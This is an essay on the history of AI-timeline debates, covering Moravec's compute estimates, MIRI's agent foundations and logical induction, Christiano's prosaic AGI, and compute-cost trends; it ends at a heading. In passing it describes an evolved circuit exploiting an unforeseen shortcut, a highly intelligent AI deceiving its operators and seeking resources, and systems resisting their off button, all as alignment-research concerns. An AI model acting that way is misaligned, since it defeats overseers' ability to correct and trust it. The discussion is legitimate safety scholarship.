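The belief that AI needed new theoretical insights is older than AI safety. In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, or, as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was McCarthy's student, recalls this as the orthodox view at the time. Moravec's own work on robot vision had convinced him that the computers were far too slow.

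Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried to calculate how much faster they needed to be. He started with the retina, because computer vision programs did similar work. A human retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.

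Matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions a second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14. Moravec expected machines that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

Moravec also attributed AI's disappointing record to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers used cheaper and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. If Moravec was right, 30 years of failure was weak evidence against the methods, because hardly anyone had tried them with more computing power. He thought faster computers also changed which methods worked. In the late 1980s, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. When computers became about ten times faster, programs appeared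 that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Ten years before debating Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's argument had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI might arrive. But he objected that the examples of progress tracking hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had long avoided because they looked limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and Moravec's trend might not apply to those problems.

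Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly better machines, but in existing conditions he considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI". In a simple model he used to illustrate this, 1,000 researchers each have a standard computer, and the hardware becomes good enough for human-level AI in year 20. If their funders fired all but ten and bought supercomputers for those ten, the hardware would be good enough in year 14, but ten people could not do enough trial and error to find the right programs.

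Moravec agreed that AI needed new ideas, but he thought they would come from many people experimenting on affordable machines, so they would arrive roughly as fast as hardware improved.

Moravec's record supports both sides. In the 1980s he forecast human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second. By his own later account, several had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and human-level AI did not follow, though robotics researchers could not use those machines. His estimate of the brain's computing power had also risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. But he foresaw that training would need far more computing power than use. He imagined factories training robot programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copying the results. A computer doing 10^14 operations a second would need about 100 years to train GPT-3,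 but one 1,000 times faster would need about 36 days. The comparison is loose because Moravec counted instructions, while these training times are based on arithmetic operations.

Yudkowsky had known Moravec's forecasts since he was twelve, when he read Moravec's book *Mind Children*. He saw this evidence and judged it weak.

### Does the brain use one learning algorithm or many?

The number of ideas that AGI needs may depend on how the brain works. Jacob Cannell compared two theories in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). In the first, evolution built the mind out of many specialized programs for tasks such as recognizing faces and choosing mates, so engineers might have to discover an equivalent for each. In the second, the brain starts with a general learning method, a rough layout and a few simple built-in circuits, and learns almost everything else. Cannell thought that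 LessWrong, where many people interested in AI safety read and wrote, had inherited too much of the first theory from its founding essays.

Cannell's biological evidence came from brains that received unusual inputs. In a 2000 study, researchers rewired young ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the features of visual cortex and supported a form of sight, though not quite as well as the normal region does. Some blind people have learned to navigate by echoes, using brain areas that usually process vision.

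Cannell's other evidence was deep learning. By 2015, simple learning methods on fast parallel chips were winning on vision and speech recognition benchmarks and had learned to play Atari video games. He concluded that simple designs combined with general learning were a path to AGI, and perhaps the only viable one. He said people had believed otherwise because, in the 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks worked on small problems but did not scale well. The theory of the time suggested that training would get stuck at poor solutions, and no theory suggested that larger networks would avoid this.

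One critic on LessWrong replied that successful networks were far less general than they looked, because researchers tuned them carefully and used different designs for images and sound. The critic argued that long-term memory and higher reasoning would need new built-in structure, and that nobody thought it was "just a question of throwing yet larger deep learning networks at the problem". The critic also asked why parrots are better at language than cats, which have much larger brains. Cannell offered to bet that parrots have more neurons in the relevant regions. He then cited a study that found neurons packed two to eight times as densely in the forebrains of parrots and songbirds as in the cerebral cortex of primates.

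Cannell's answer about parrots was good, but it didn't refute the critic's main point that, even if the brain does run on one learning algorithm, the networks of 2015 might not have used anything like it. The ferret evidence made it more plausible that a simple design exists, but only experiments on larger artificial networks could show whether researchers had already found one.

### Christiano and prosaic AGI

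In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued that safety researchers should take seriously what he called "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave it a reasonable chance, more than 10%, and knew of no convincing argument against the possibility. He thought one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data did surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think.

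Christiano's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with the insight argument probably being right, but his case did not need a higher figure. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of safety research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. Any eventual AGI would also probably use many of the same techniques, so the work would be useful even if some large idea was still missing.

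Christiano could therefore change his research without first deciding how many new ideas AGI needed. He also did so without the scaling papers, relying on machine learning's general track record. The Baidu study came out a year later.

Christiano gave much the same reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), recorded that August. He worked mainly on systems that learn because it seemed reasonably likely that powerful AI would be built that way, and because learning would probably play a part even if other techniques did too. When the interviewers asked what he would think if he found out that prosaic AI was not the route to AGI, he said that views about timelines would shift a lot, but he had no strong view on whether his own would get longer or shorter. Someone whose forecast rested mainly on scaling would presumably have expected their timelines to get longer.

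Much of the interview concerns a separate disagreement with MIRI over whether anyone could make prosaic AGI safe. Christiano was considerably more hopeful than MIRI, and he added that very few people in machine learning shared MIRI's intuitions about the difficulty or even understood where they came from.

### AlphaGo and the number of missing ideas

Three years before GPT-3, MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its senior staff now considered early AGI more likely than they had before. Some of their reasons were social, such as growing funding for AI and the number of leading research groups that openly aimed at AGI. Another reason was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players.

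MIRI did not regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance. It concluded that existing techniques "run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task as difficult as professional Go, and so lowered its estimate of how many significant conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other domains.

MIRI's researchers changed their views only modestly. On average, they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. They also put more weight on scenarios where AGI resembled the machine learning of the day, and said this was affecting their research priorities. But they disagreed among themselves, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035.

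This is good evidence that MIRI did notice scaling. Its staff saw a striking example, described it in terms of scale and changed their forecasts. But they treated it as evidence about how many breakthroughs remained, and nobody can say how far one famous victory should lower that number. Learning curves are instead evidence about how much further existing methods will go with more computing power.

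On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that his intuition about how far transformers, the network design behind the GPT models, could go had been wrong. He recalled telling people that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI, and said that GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, had gone further than he thought that approach would.

He conceded that he had misjudged how far one approach would go. He did not say that it would reach AGI without further ideas, so he conceded less than some people have thought. He also did not say exactly when he had made the earlier remarks, but it can't have been before 2017, when the transformer was introduced.

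In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky also admitted that in 2006 he had not foreseen that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their parameters, would become the method of choice. He thought only a handful of leading neural network researchers could have known. If a few specialists already had the right idea, or most of it, then the second premise, that nobody knew the right algorithm, was partly wrong, and outsiders had no easy way to find out.

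### How many new ideas did today's systems need?

The three main advances between the networks of 2016 and today's AI systems are transformers, training on human feedback, and large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. The last rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its intermediate steps. OpenAI's first model of this kind was o1.

Transformers, human feedback and reinforcement learning look much more like Christiano's prosaic AGI than like the fundamental mathematical insights MIRI had in mind in 2013. None of them is a theory of intelligence. Transformers already existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and DeepMind had built its 2018 safety agenda around human feedback. Reinforcement learning is older still, and AlphaGo had used it.

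But modest ideas can have large effects. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky challenged the assumption in Cotra's report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a fixed task every two to three years. By his reckoning, this meant that a network built with the techniques available before transformers should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the computing power, and that a program using 2006 techniques should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only starting to find workable ways to train networks with many layers. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, Open Philanthropy denies that its model has these implications. Still, the example is a good reason to doubt that computing power alone could have replaced the ideas of those years.

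*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with getting the scaling hypothesis right but considers its forecast of AGI in the 2050s no longer plausible. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the estimate would prove too late, but the report was a better guide to how far the existing approach would go than his expectations were.

Reinforcement learning has revived the old argument. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly badly. A reasoning model can improve through more reinforcement learning or by writing a longer chain of reasoning for each question. In OpenAI's charts for o1 on a mathematics competition, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used for either, but only half as steeply for training. Ord calculated that raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation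 per answer, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Ord then estimated what it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Each jump had used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier estimates suggested that a user would need about 1,000 times as much computation per answer to get the same benefit. Reinforcement learning requires twice as many factors of ten as that, or about a million times as much computation. Ord argued that the first gains had added little to the total cost of training because companies started with so little reinforcement learning that they could multiply it many times.

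Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, sees the same kind of curve and is much more optimistic. In early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that reinforcement learning was showing the same scaling as pre-training, on a wide variety of tasks as well as mathematics contests. He expected it to generalize as pre-training had. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of text, did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to handle tasks it had never seen. He still held the view he had written down in 2017, that clever new methods matter much less than a short list of basics: the amount of computing power and data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

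Ord and Amodei both describe performance that rises with the logarithm of training, but they disagree about what follows from it. Ord worries about how much more training each further gain requires. He worked mainly from one mathematics benchmark, which provides little evidence about whether practice on some tasks improves performance on others. Amodei's optimism depends heavily on such generalization. He has seen unpublished results that Ord has not, but he also has a commercial interest in the answer, and he gave Patel no figures for the slope.

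The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, also raised an objection close to the original insight argument. He attributed it loosely to Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher. According to this objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need so much data, or specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet, so companies may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed it was puzzling that models train on trillions of words while people learn from far fewer, but he guessed that this probably would not matter. He said that a human brain begins life with structure from evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers, so its training may also have to provide some of what evolution provides for people.

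## Did the focus on agent foundations turn attention away from deep learning?

At MIRI, the focus on agent foundations did turn attention away from deep learning, partly by design. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "uncrowded" problems, which few people were studying and which ordinary AI research might not solve along the way. They left out program verification, for example, which they considered crucial for reliable software, because it already had an active research community. Deep learning was far more crowded. But researchers may also have chosen agent foundations because of what they already believed about AI, in which case the agenda did not cause them to neglect scaling.

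### What agent foundations researchers worked on

The problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda arise because the usual mathematical models of a reasoner leave out things that a real AI system would face. For instance, the models put the reasoner outside the world it studies, while a real AI system runs on a computer inside that world. Under standard decision theory, a program playing against an exact copy of itself should also betray the copy, even though both programs must make the same choice and would do better by cooperating. Another problem is how to design goals that give a system no reason to press its own off button or to stop people from pressing it.

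Soares and Fallenstein compared this work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that considers every possible sequence of moves and works backward from the endings. No computer can search that far, but anyone who understands the ideal can see what a practical program has to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence.

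They did not think testing was enough. In one experiment, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more intelligent system might find shortcuts that no test had covered.

### How to assign probabilities to unproved mathematics

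The best-known result of the program concerns logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. Someone who hasn't calculated it should presumably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, then

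P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*).

The theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the probability that the digit is a 7 has to be 0 or 1. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so in formal logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, if the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must be certain that it isn't.

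Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this assumption with an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the reasoner prices each share at the probability it assigns to the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. Traders are programs that buy and sell according to any strategy they can compute reasonably quickly. The reasoner passes the test if no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

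Suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader can sell one share for each such digit and will have to pay out on about a tenth of them. The average profit per share is

$0.50 − (0.10 × $1.00) = $0.40,

or about $400 for every thousand digits, without limit. If the price were always 2 cents, a trader could buy shares instead and make an average of 8 cents on each. Only prices close to 10 cents prevent this, unless someone has a fast way to predict the digits. Traders would then use that method, and the reasoner would have to learn it too.

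Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that passes this test. They proved that it learns many mathematical patterns long before it can verify them, and that it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. They also described it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely inefficient, and its guarantees apply only in the long run.

A learning curve might show that larger networks make better guesses about mathematics, but it could not have solved this problem, because it would not show what rule a reasoner with limited time should follow. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, later described MIRI's view that training a network to predict mathematics leaves the question unanswered, hidden inside the network.

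Learning curves did matter to whether the problem was worth working on. If AGI was likely to be a very large neural network, its builders might have no use for the theorem, and they might finish before anyone found a way to apply it.

### MIRI's reason for avoiding gradient descent

By 2018 MIRI had a strategic argument for staying away from deep learning that did not depend on deep learning failing. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares granted that people might build AGI without understanding intelligence. Evolution had produced human intelligence by keeping whatever small changes worked. But it had selected people for having descendants, and they came to want other things, such as ice cream and birth control. Training a network by gradient descent might likewise produce a very capable system with goals its trainers never intended.

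Soares, who was MIRI's executive director and wrote the update with other staff, thought that an AGI built on the principles of existing systems would be "too opaque to align in practice". Aligning a system means making it reliably pursue the goals people intend. He expected the problem to remain even if researchers made major progress on making existing systems more robust.

MIRI therefore wanted to replace gradient descent with "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". The new methods would apply just as widely, but people could understand what they were doing. Soares was not trying to match machine learning's speed or efficiency, and he said the new algorithms would not sort cat pictures anytime soon. MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

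This is quite different from disbelief in scaling. Soares wrote that recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of his colleagues, and that many of them thought AGI might come soon, though they disagreed about how likely this was. But he did not discuss learning curves, and people can take a risk seriously without thinking it the most likely outcome.

Scaling evidence still mattered a great deal to the plan, because MIRI had to find new foundations before someone else reached AGI with gradient descent, and then AI developers had to adopt them. Soares recognized part of this difficulty, writing that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. A slow, impractical replacement for gradient descent would be little help then. Someone who shared Soares's fear of opaque systems but expected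 scaling to continue would have had good reason to try to make neural networks less opaque instead.

### The disagreement with Christiano

Paul Christiano, who wanted safety researchers to prepare for prosaic AGI, disagreed with MIRI about whether anyone could align a system produced by gradient descent. Taylor, who worked at MIRI until mid-2017, described the choice that year as one between aligning "messy" AGI and developing "principled" AGI based on something like probability theory. She checked her account of MIRI's main intuitions with Soares.

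The two sides agreed about most of the dangers. Both thought that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that it would probably try to gain resources and deceive its operators, and that fixing one fault at a time would not solve the underlying problem.

At MIRI, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein thought that people needed to understand why an AI system did what it did. Taylor's example was minimax, a game-playing method in which a program picks the move that leaves it best off after its opponent's best reply. A person can follow this reasoning because human players do something similar. If people understood general intelligence this well, they could explain an AI system's actions in the same way. MIRI's researchers found it hard to see why anyone should trust a system without that kind of explanation.

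Christiano had found in his research that a technical problem usually either has a workable solution or is impossible for an identifiable reason. Nobody had identified a reason why messy AI would be impossible to align, so he wanted to keep proposing solutions until one worked or a basic obstacle appeared. He also thought safety researchers were too small a part of the field to expect to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, so they should find ways to align whatever kind worked best. He suspected that good reasoning was as messy as biology and that AI systems would therefore usually have to learn it.

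More evidence for scaling would have strengthened Christiano's argument that a principled alternative could not compete, but it would not have shown that anyone could make a messy system safe. So Christiano and Soares could have accepted the same learning curves and still chosen different research. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach and thought agent foundations might help with part of it.

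### Dewey's estimate for Open Philanthropy

Also in 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to estimate how useful agent foundations would be. He used MIRI's term "highly reliable agent design" for the part of the agenda that included logical uncertainty and decision theory.

Dewey thought there was roughly a 25% chance that this theory would apply to advanced AI systems. He also worried that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about it. Given both points, he estimated that it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if the theory matured and researchers did little other safety work. But he was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

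Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the AI of 2017. He thought the theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon, because it would then probably resemble existing machine learning. By this reasoning, evidence for scaling should have made agent foundations look less useful. Dewey cited no learning curves, however. His main evidence was that he could find no case where anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design or repair a real AI system.

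Soares replied that basic theory often helps less directly, as probability theory had helped machine learning. He also argued that small early design decisions can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. More than 40 years later, that choice was still a major source of security flaws.

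Dewey supported some funding even at 10%, because hardly anyone else was likely to pay for the work. In October 2017 his employer, Open Philanthropy, recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), one important reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine learning researcher. On balance, its technical advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy skeptical. The grant was a bet on an unlikely but valuable outcome, so it is poor evidence that the field's largest funder expected deep learning to stall.

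The research was hard to evaluate partly because its supporters disagreed about how it would help. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish several of their arguments, and scaling affects each one differently:

- **Building a safe system from scratch.** A precise theory might let people build at least one advanced AI system that they understood. Rapid scaling is a serious problem for this plan, because the builders of neural networks might get to AGI first.
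- **Predicting any system.** A more powerful theory might let people predict the behavior of every AI system, including a neural network. Scaling is less of a problem here, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument.
- **Reducing confusion.** MIRI most often argued that people would have a better chance of making AI safe once they were less confused about minds and goals. This is so general that a learning curve could hardly count against it. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that an imprecise theory would be too many steps away from real AI systems to help.

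### Did the agenda come before the doubts about scaling?

It did not. Yudkowsky was already arguing in 2008 that AI needed new ideas, and MIRI argued the same in 2013, a year before it published its agent foundations agenda. People who thought the central ideas about intelligence were still missing had obvious reasons to look for them with mathematics and to discount trends in existing methods, so this earlier view of AI probably caused both.

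But a research program can also preserve an old view, because it affects who joins and what they discuss. In the 2018 update, Soares wrote that until recently MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It had also required new researchers to have very similar taste in problems. Many of its staff had a background in physics, and the programmers tended to be interested in formal logic, probability or the theory of programming languages. Such a group was unlikely to include many people who trained large neural networks and watched their learning curves.

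The rules of an online forum for agent foundations had a similar effect. When one reader complained that the forum excluded practical work, another participant replied that the forum had to be "not about the latest AI techniques". A researcher working for MIRI explained that a post on whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but one on how well deep learning did on standard tasks would be off topic. That rule would probably have excluded the Baidu study of learning curves.

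The same discussion shows that interest in practical AI did not necessarily lead people to believe in scaling. The reader who complained expected AGI within 10 to 15 years and thought MIRI's theory would not be ready, but expected AGI to combine many specialized techniques rather than rely on a single general method. A different participant pointed out that neural networks had been around for a long time and improved whenever computers got faster.

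In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong discussion, another reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the AI itself, and thought the two had to develop together. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. That would have been a good reason for MIRI to follow progress in AI more closely, whether or not scaling continued.

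There is also good evidence that agent foundations did not simply crowd out machine learning. In July 2016, MIRI announced in a blog post, *New paper*, that it would spend about half its time on its new machine learning agenda. Taylor and Andrew Critch worked on both that agenda and *Logical Induction* that year. Christiano had written a paper on logical uncertainty for MIRI in 2014, two years before he made the case for preparing for prosaic AGI.

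MIRI's machine learning work did not get far, though. In 2017 MIRI published Soares's ratings of its recent progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He gave logical uncertainty and a closely related topic a 5 for 2016. The two headings that covered most of the machine learning agenda received a 1 and a 2, and he predicted a 1 for each in 2017. The agenda was new, so low scores for 2016 are not surprising. Then in July MIRI (2017) reported that its priorities had shifted after Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left and four other researchers joined. Taylor and LaVictoire had both helped write the machine learning agenda. In a group this small, a few departures could change the direction of research without anyone reconsidering the evidence on scaling.

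MIRI's size also makes it an unlikely cause of neglect across the whole field. MIRI (2017) put its spending for that year at roughly $1.9 million, and in the fall of 2016 it had seven technical researchers. By then, Open Philanthropy had given about $5.5 million to a new AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI had argued for the importance of AI risk earlier than almost anyone, so its influence was large for its budget. But *Concrete Problems* and the 2018 reward modeling agenda came from researchers at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind who used deep learning in their own work, and those papers did not base their arguments on learning curves either.

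### Hands-on knowledge and secrecy

Critics have also argued that MIRI lacked practical knowledge of machine learning. One critic, who had worked in and around the field since the 1990s, compared MIRI's papers to Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI from hand-written facts and logical rules. This critic thought that many brilliant people had wrongly expected to find a clean, understandable core of intelligence, and that anyone who tried to make a small robot recognize objects would quickly learn otherwise. The robot receives large arrays of numbers and turns them into a guess about the object using another large array that nobody can easily interpret.

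Another person replied that Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc and similar projects for years, and that hoping for an elegant theory based on probability might be a mistake, but a different one from theirs. The critic accepted the correction but still thought MIRI's work of that period was a little off.

The criticism fairly describes MIRI's staff, and practical experience might have made them less hopeful about replacing gradient descent. It is less convincing as an explanation of why researchers discounted scaling. Yonatan Bisk and his colleagues, for example, had plenty of experience with language models and still doubted scaling a month before GPT-3.

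It is especially hard to know what MIRI's researchers thought about deep learning after 2017, because they stopped publishing most of their work. They had begun some private projects that year, and in the 2018 update Soares announced that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them. One reason was that a better understanding of intelligence might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares hoped some discoveries would be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster. Others might be like probability theory, which had helped people develop machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find. Another reason was that its researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

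Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful outside criticism. MIRI later warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, so the lack of learning curves in its publications from these years is weak evidence that its staff ignored them. But secrecy also gave outsiders who knew the scaling results fewer chances to explain why they mattered to MIRI's plans.

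### What became of the program

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), published seven months after GPT-3, Soares wrote that the attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. They stopped partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. He did not mention GPT-3 or scaling laws, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

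MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, nearly four times as much as in 2017. When the project failed, some of its researchers left, some tried to rescue it, and others looked for new ideas. But the failure did not persuade MIRI's leaders to adopt the approaches popular elsewhere, and they remained pessimistic about most of them. This suggests that they objected to deep learning more because of safety than because they doubted how far it would scale.

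MIRI's 2020 announcement concerned only the newer directions that had begun in 2017, although people sometimes read it as MIRI giving up on agent foundations. Other researchers continued that work, including Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be wrong. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, published a comparison of 11 proposals for making prosaic AGI safe.

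The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, said at the start of 2024 that the institute no longer expected technical alignment work to succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected and made it seem more plausible that people could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll in the fall of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI.

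Bourgon had also found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings about AI than he expected. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. By the end of 2024, it had a communications team and a technical AI governance team, and was hiring for both (MIRI, 2024).

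## Why did fast growth in computing power look like a reason for doubt?

The growth came mostly from increased spending, and nobody could keep raising spending that fast for long. MIRI published little about trends in computing power, but two research fellows at the Future of Humanity Institute, Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, published analyses of the best-known trend between July 2018 and February 2019. Both expected the trend to end within about a decade, and Garfinkel also doubted that it was a good reason to expect AGI soon.

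### OpenAI's estimate of the trend

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, and AlphaGo Zero. Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in power about every two years, would have produced only sevenfold growth over the same period. The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which still appears in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, but OpenAI later changed it to 3.4 months.

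In an appendix to the post's main text, which is headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI explained its method. AlexNet, for example, trained for about five and a half days on two chips, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. OpenAI assumed that they averaged a third of that speed, which gives

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 = 0.0057 petaflop/s-days.

Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

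Until 2014, most of the large runs used one to eight chips. From 2014 to 2016, most used 10 to 100, and after that, new training methods and specialized hardware allowed many more. Better chips explained part of the trend, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI knew that cost would eventually stop the growth in computing power. But the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the absolute limits looked distant. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and it urged people to start addressing safety and misuse immediately.

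### How long could anyone afford it?

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated when the largest training run would cost more than anyone could pay. At the prices Google charged the public for its chips, the final training run of AlphaGo Zero alone would have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own cost was about a tenth of that, and he put the total, including trial runs, at about $10 million.

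Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, and Carey took that as the most a company could spend on one run. He assumed a limit of 1% of national output for the US government, or $200 billion, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey worked out that the cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left is

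years left = (years for the cost to rise tenfold) × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ present cost).

A company could spend at most 2,000 times the present cost, which would sustain the trend for 3.7 to 4.6 years. The government could spend at most 20,000 times the present cost, which would sustain it for 4.9 to 6.0 years. If specialized chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey concluded that it would end within 3.5 to 10 years, or between about 2022 and 2028, and he stressed that it might end sooner.

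He made a small arithmetic error by entering 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, where the formula needed 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this makes the company and government dates three to six months earlier, which hardly affects his conclusion.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction. By his figures, companies would have dropped out by then, and a government could keep up for only about one more year.

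### What the trend might reach before it ended

Carey also asked what the largest runs might achieve before the money ran out. He considered an AI system with enough computation to simulate a human brain for 18 years. If it learned as efficiently as a person, with similar built-in knowledge and similar data, it should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain, with a median of 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Running that for a childhood takes

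1,000 × 365 × 18 = 6.6 million petaflop/s-days.

AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation. At the 2018 rate of growth, the largest training runs would reach 6.6 million petaflop/s-days in about three and a half years, shortly before companies reached their spending limit.

Estimates of how much computation the brain does differed so much that they could support almost any forecast. By the lowest estimate, which Carey attributed to Moravec, a childhood's worth of computation was only 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that. By the highest, which was based on simulating the brain's chemistry, it was about 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, far more than the trend could reach.

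Carey made two other comparisons. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person roughly 300 years at an hour a game. The trend would reach the computing power needed to simulate a brain for 300 years only 14 months after reaching the amount needed for 18 years. Simulating the evolution of the brain would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, which he thought was decades away even if spending rose rapidly. He guessed that AGI would be easier than simulating evolution, but could not say whether it would take more or less computing power than simulating a brain for 300 years.

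As a simpler test, he suggested asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought AGI was further away should expect it to take more than six years.

Someone who accepted all of Carey's analysis could reasonably have raised their probability of AGI by the mid-2020s and lowered it for the years just after, when compute would grow much more slowly. The analysis therefore gave some support to both short and long timelines.

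### Garfinkel's argument about diminishing returns

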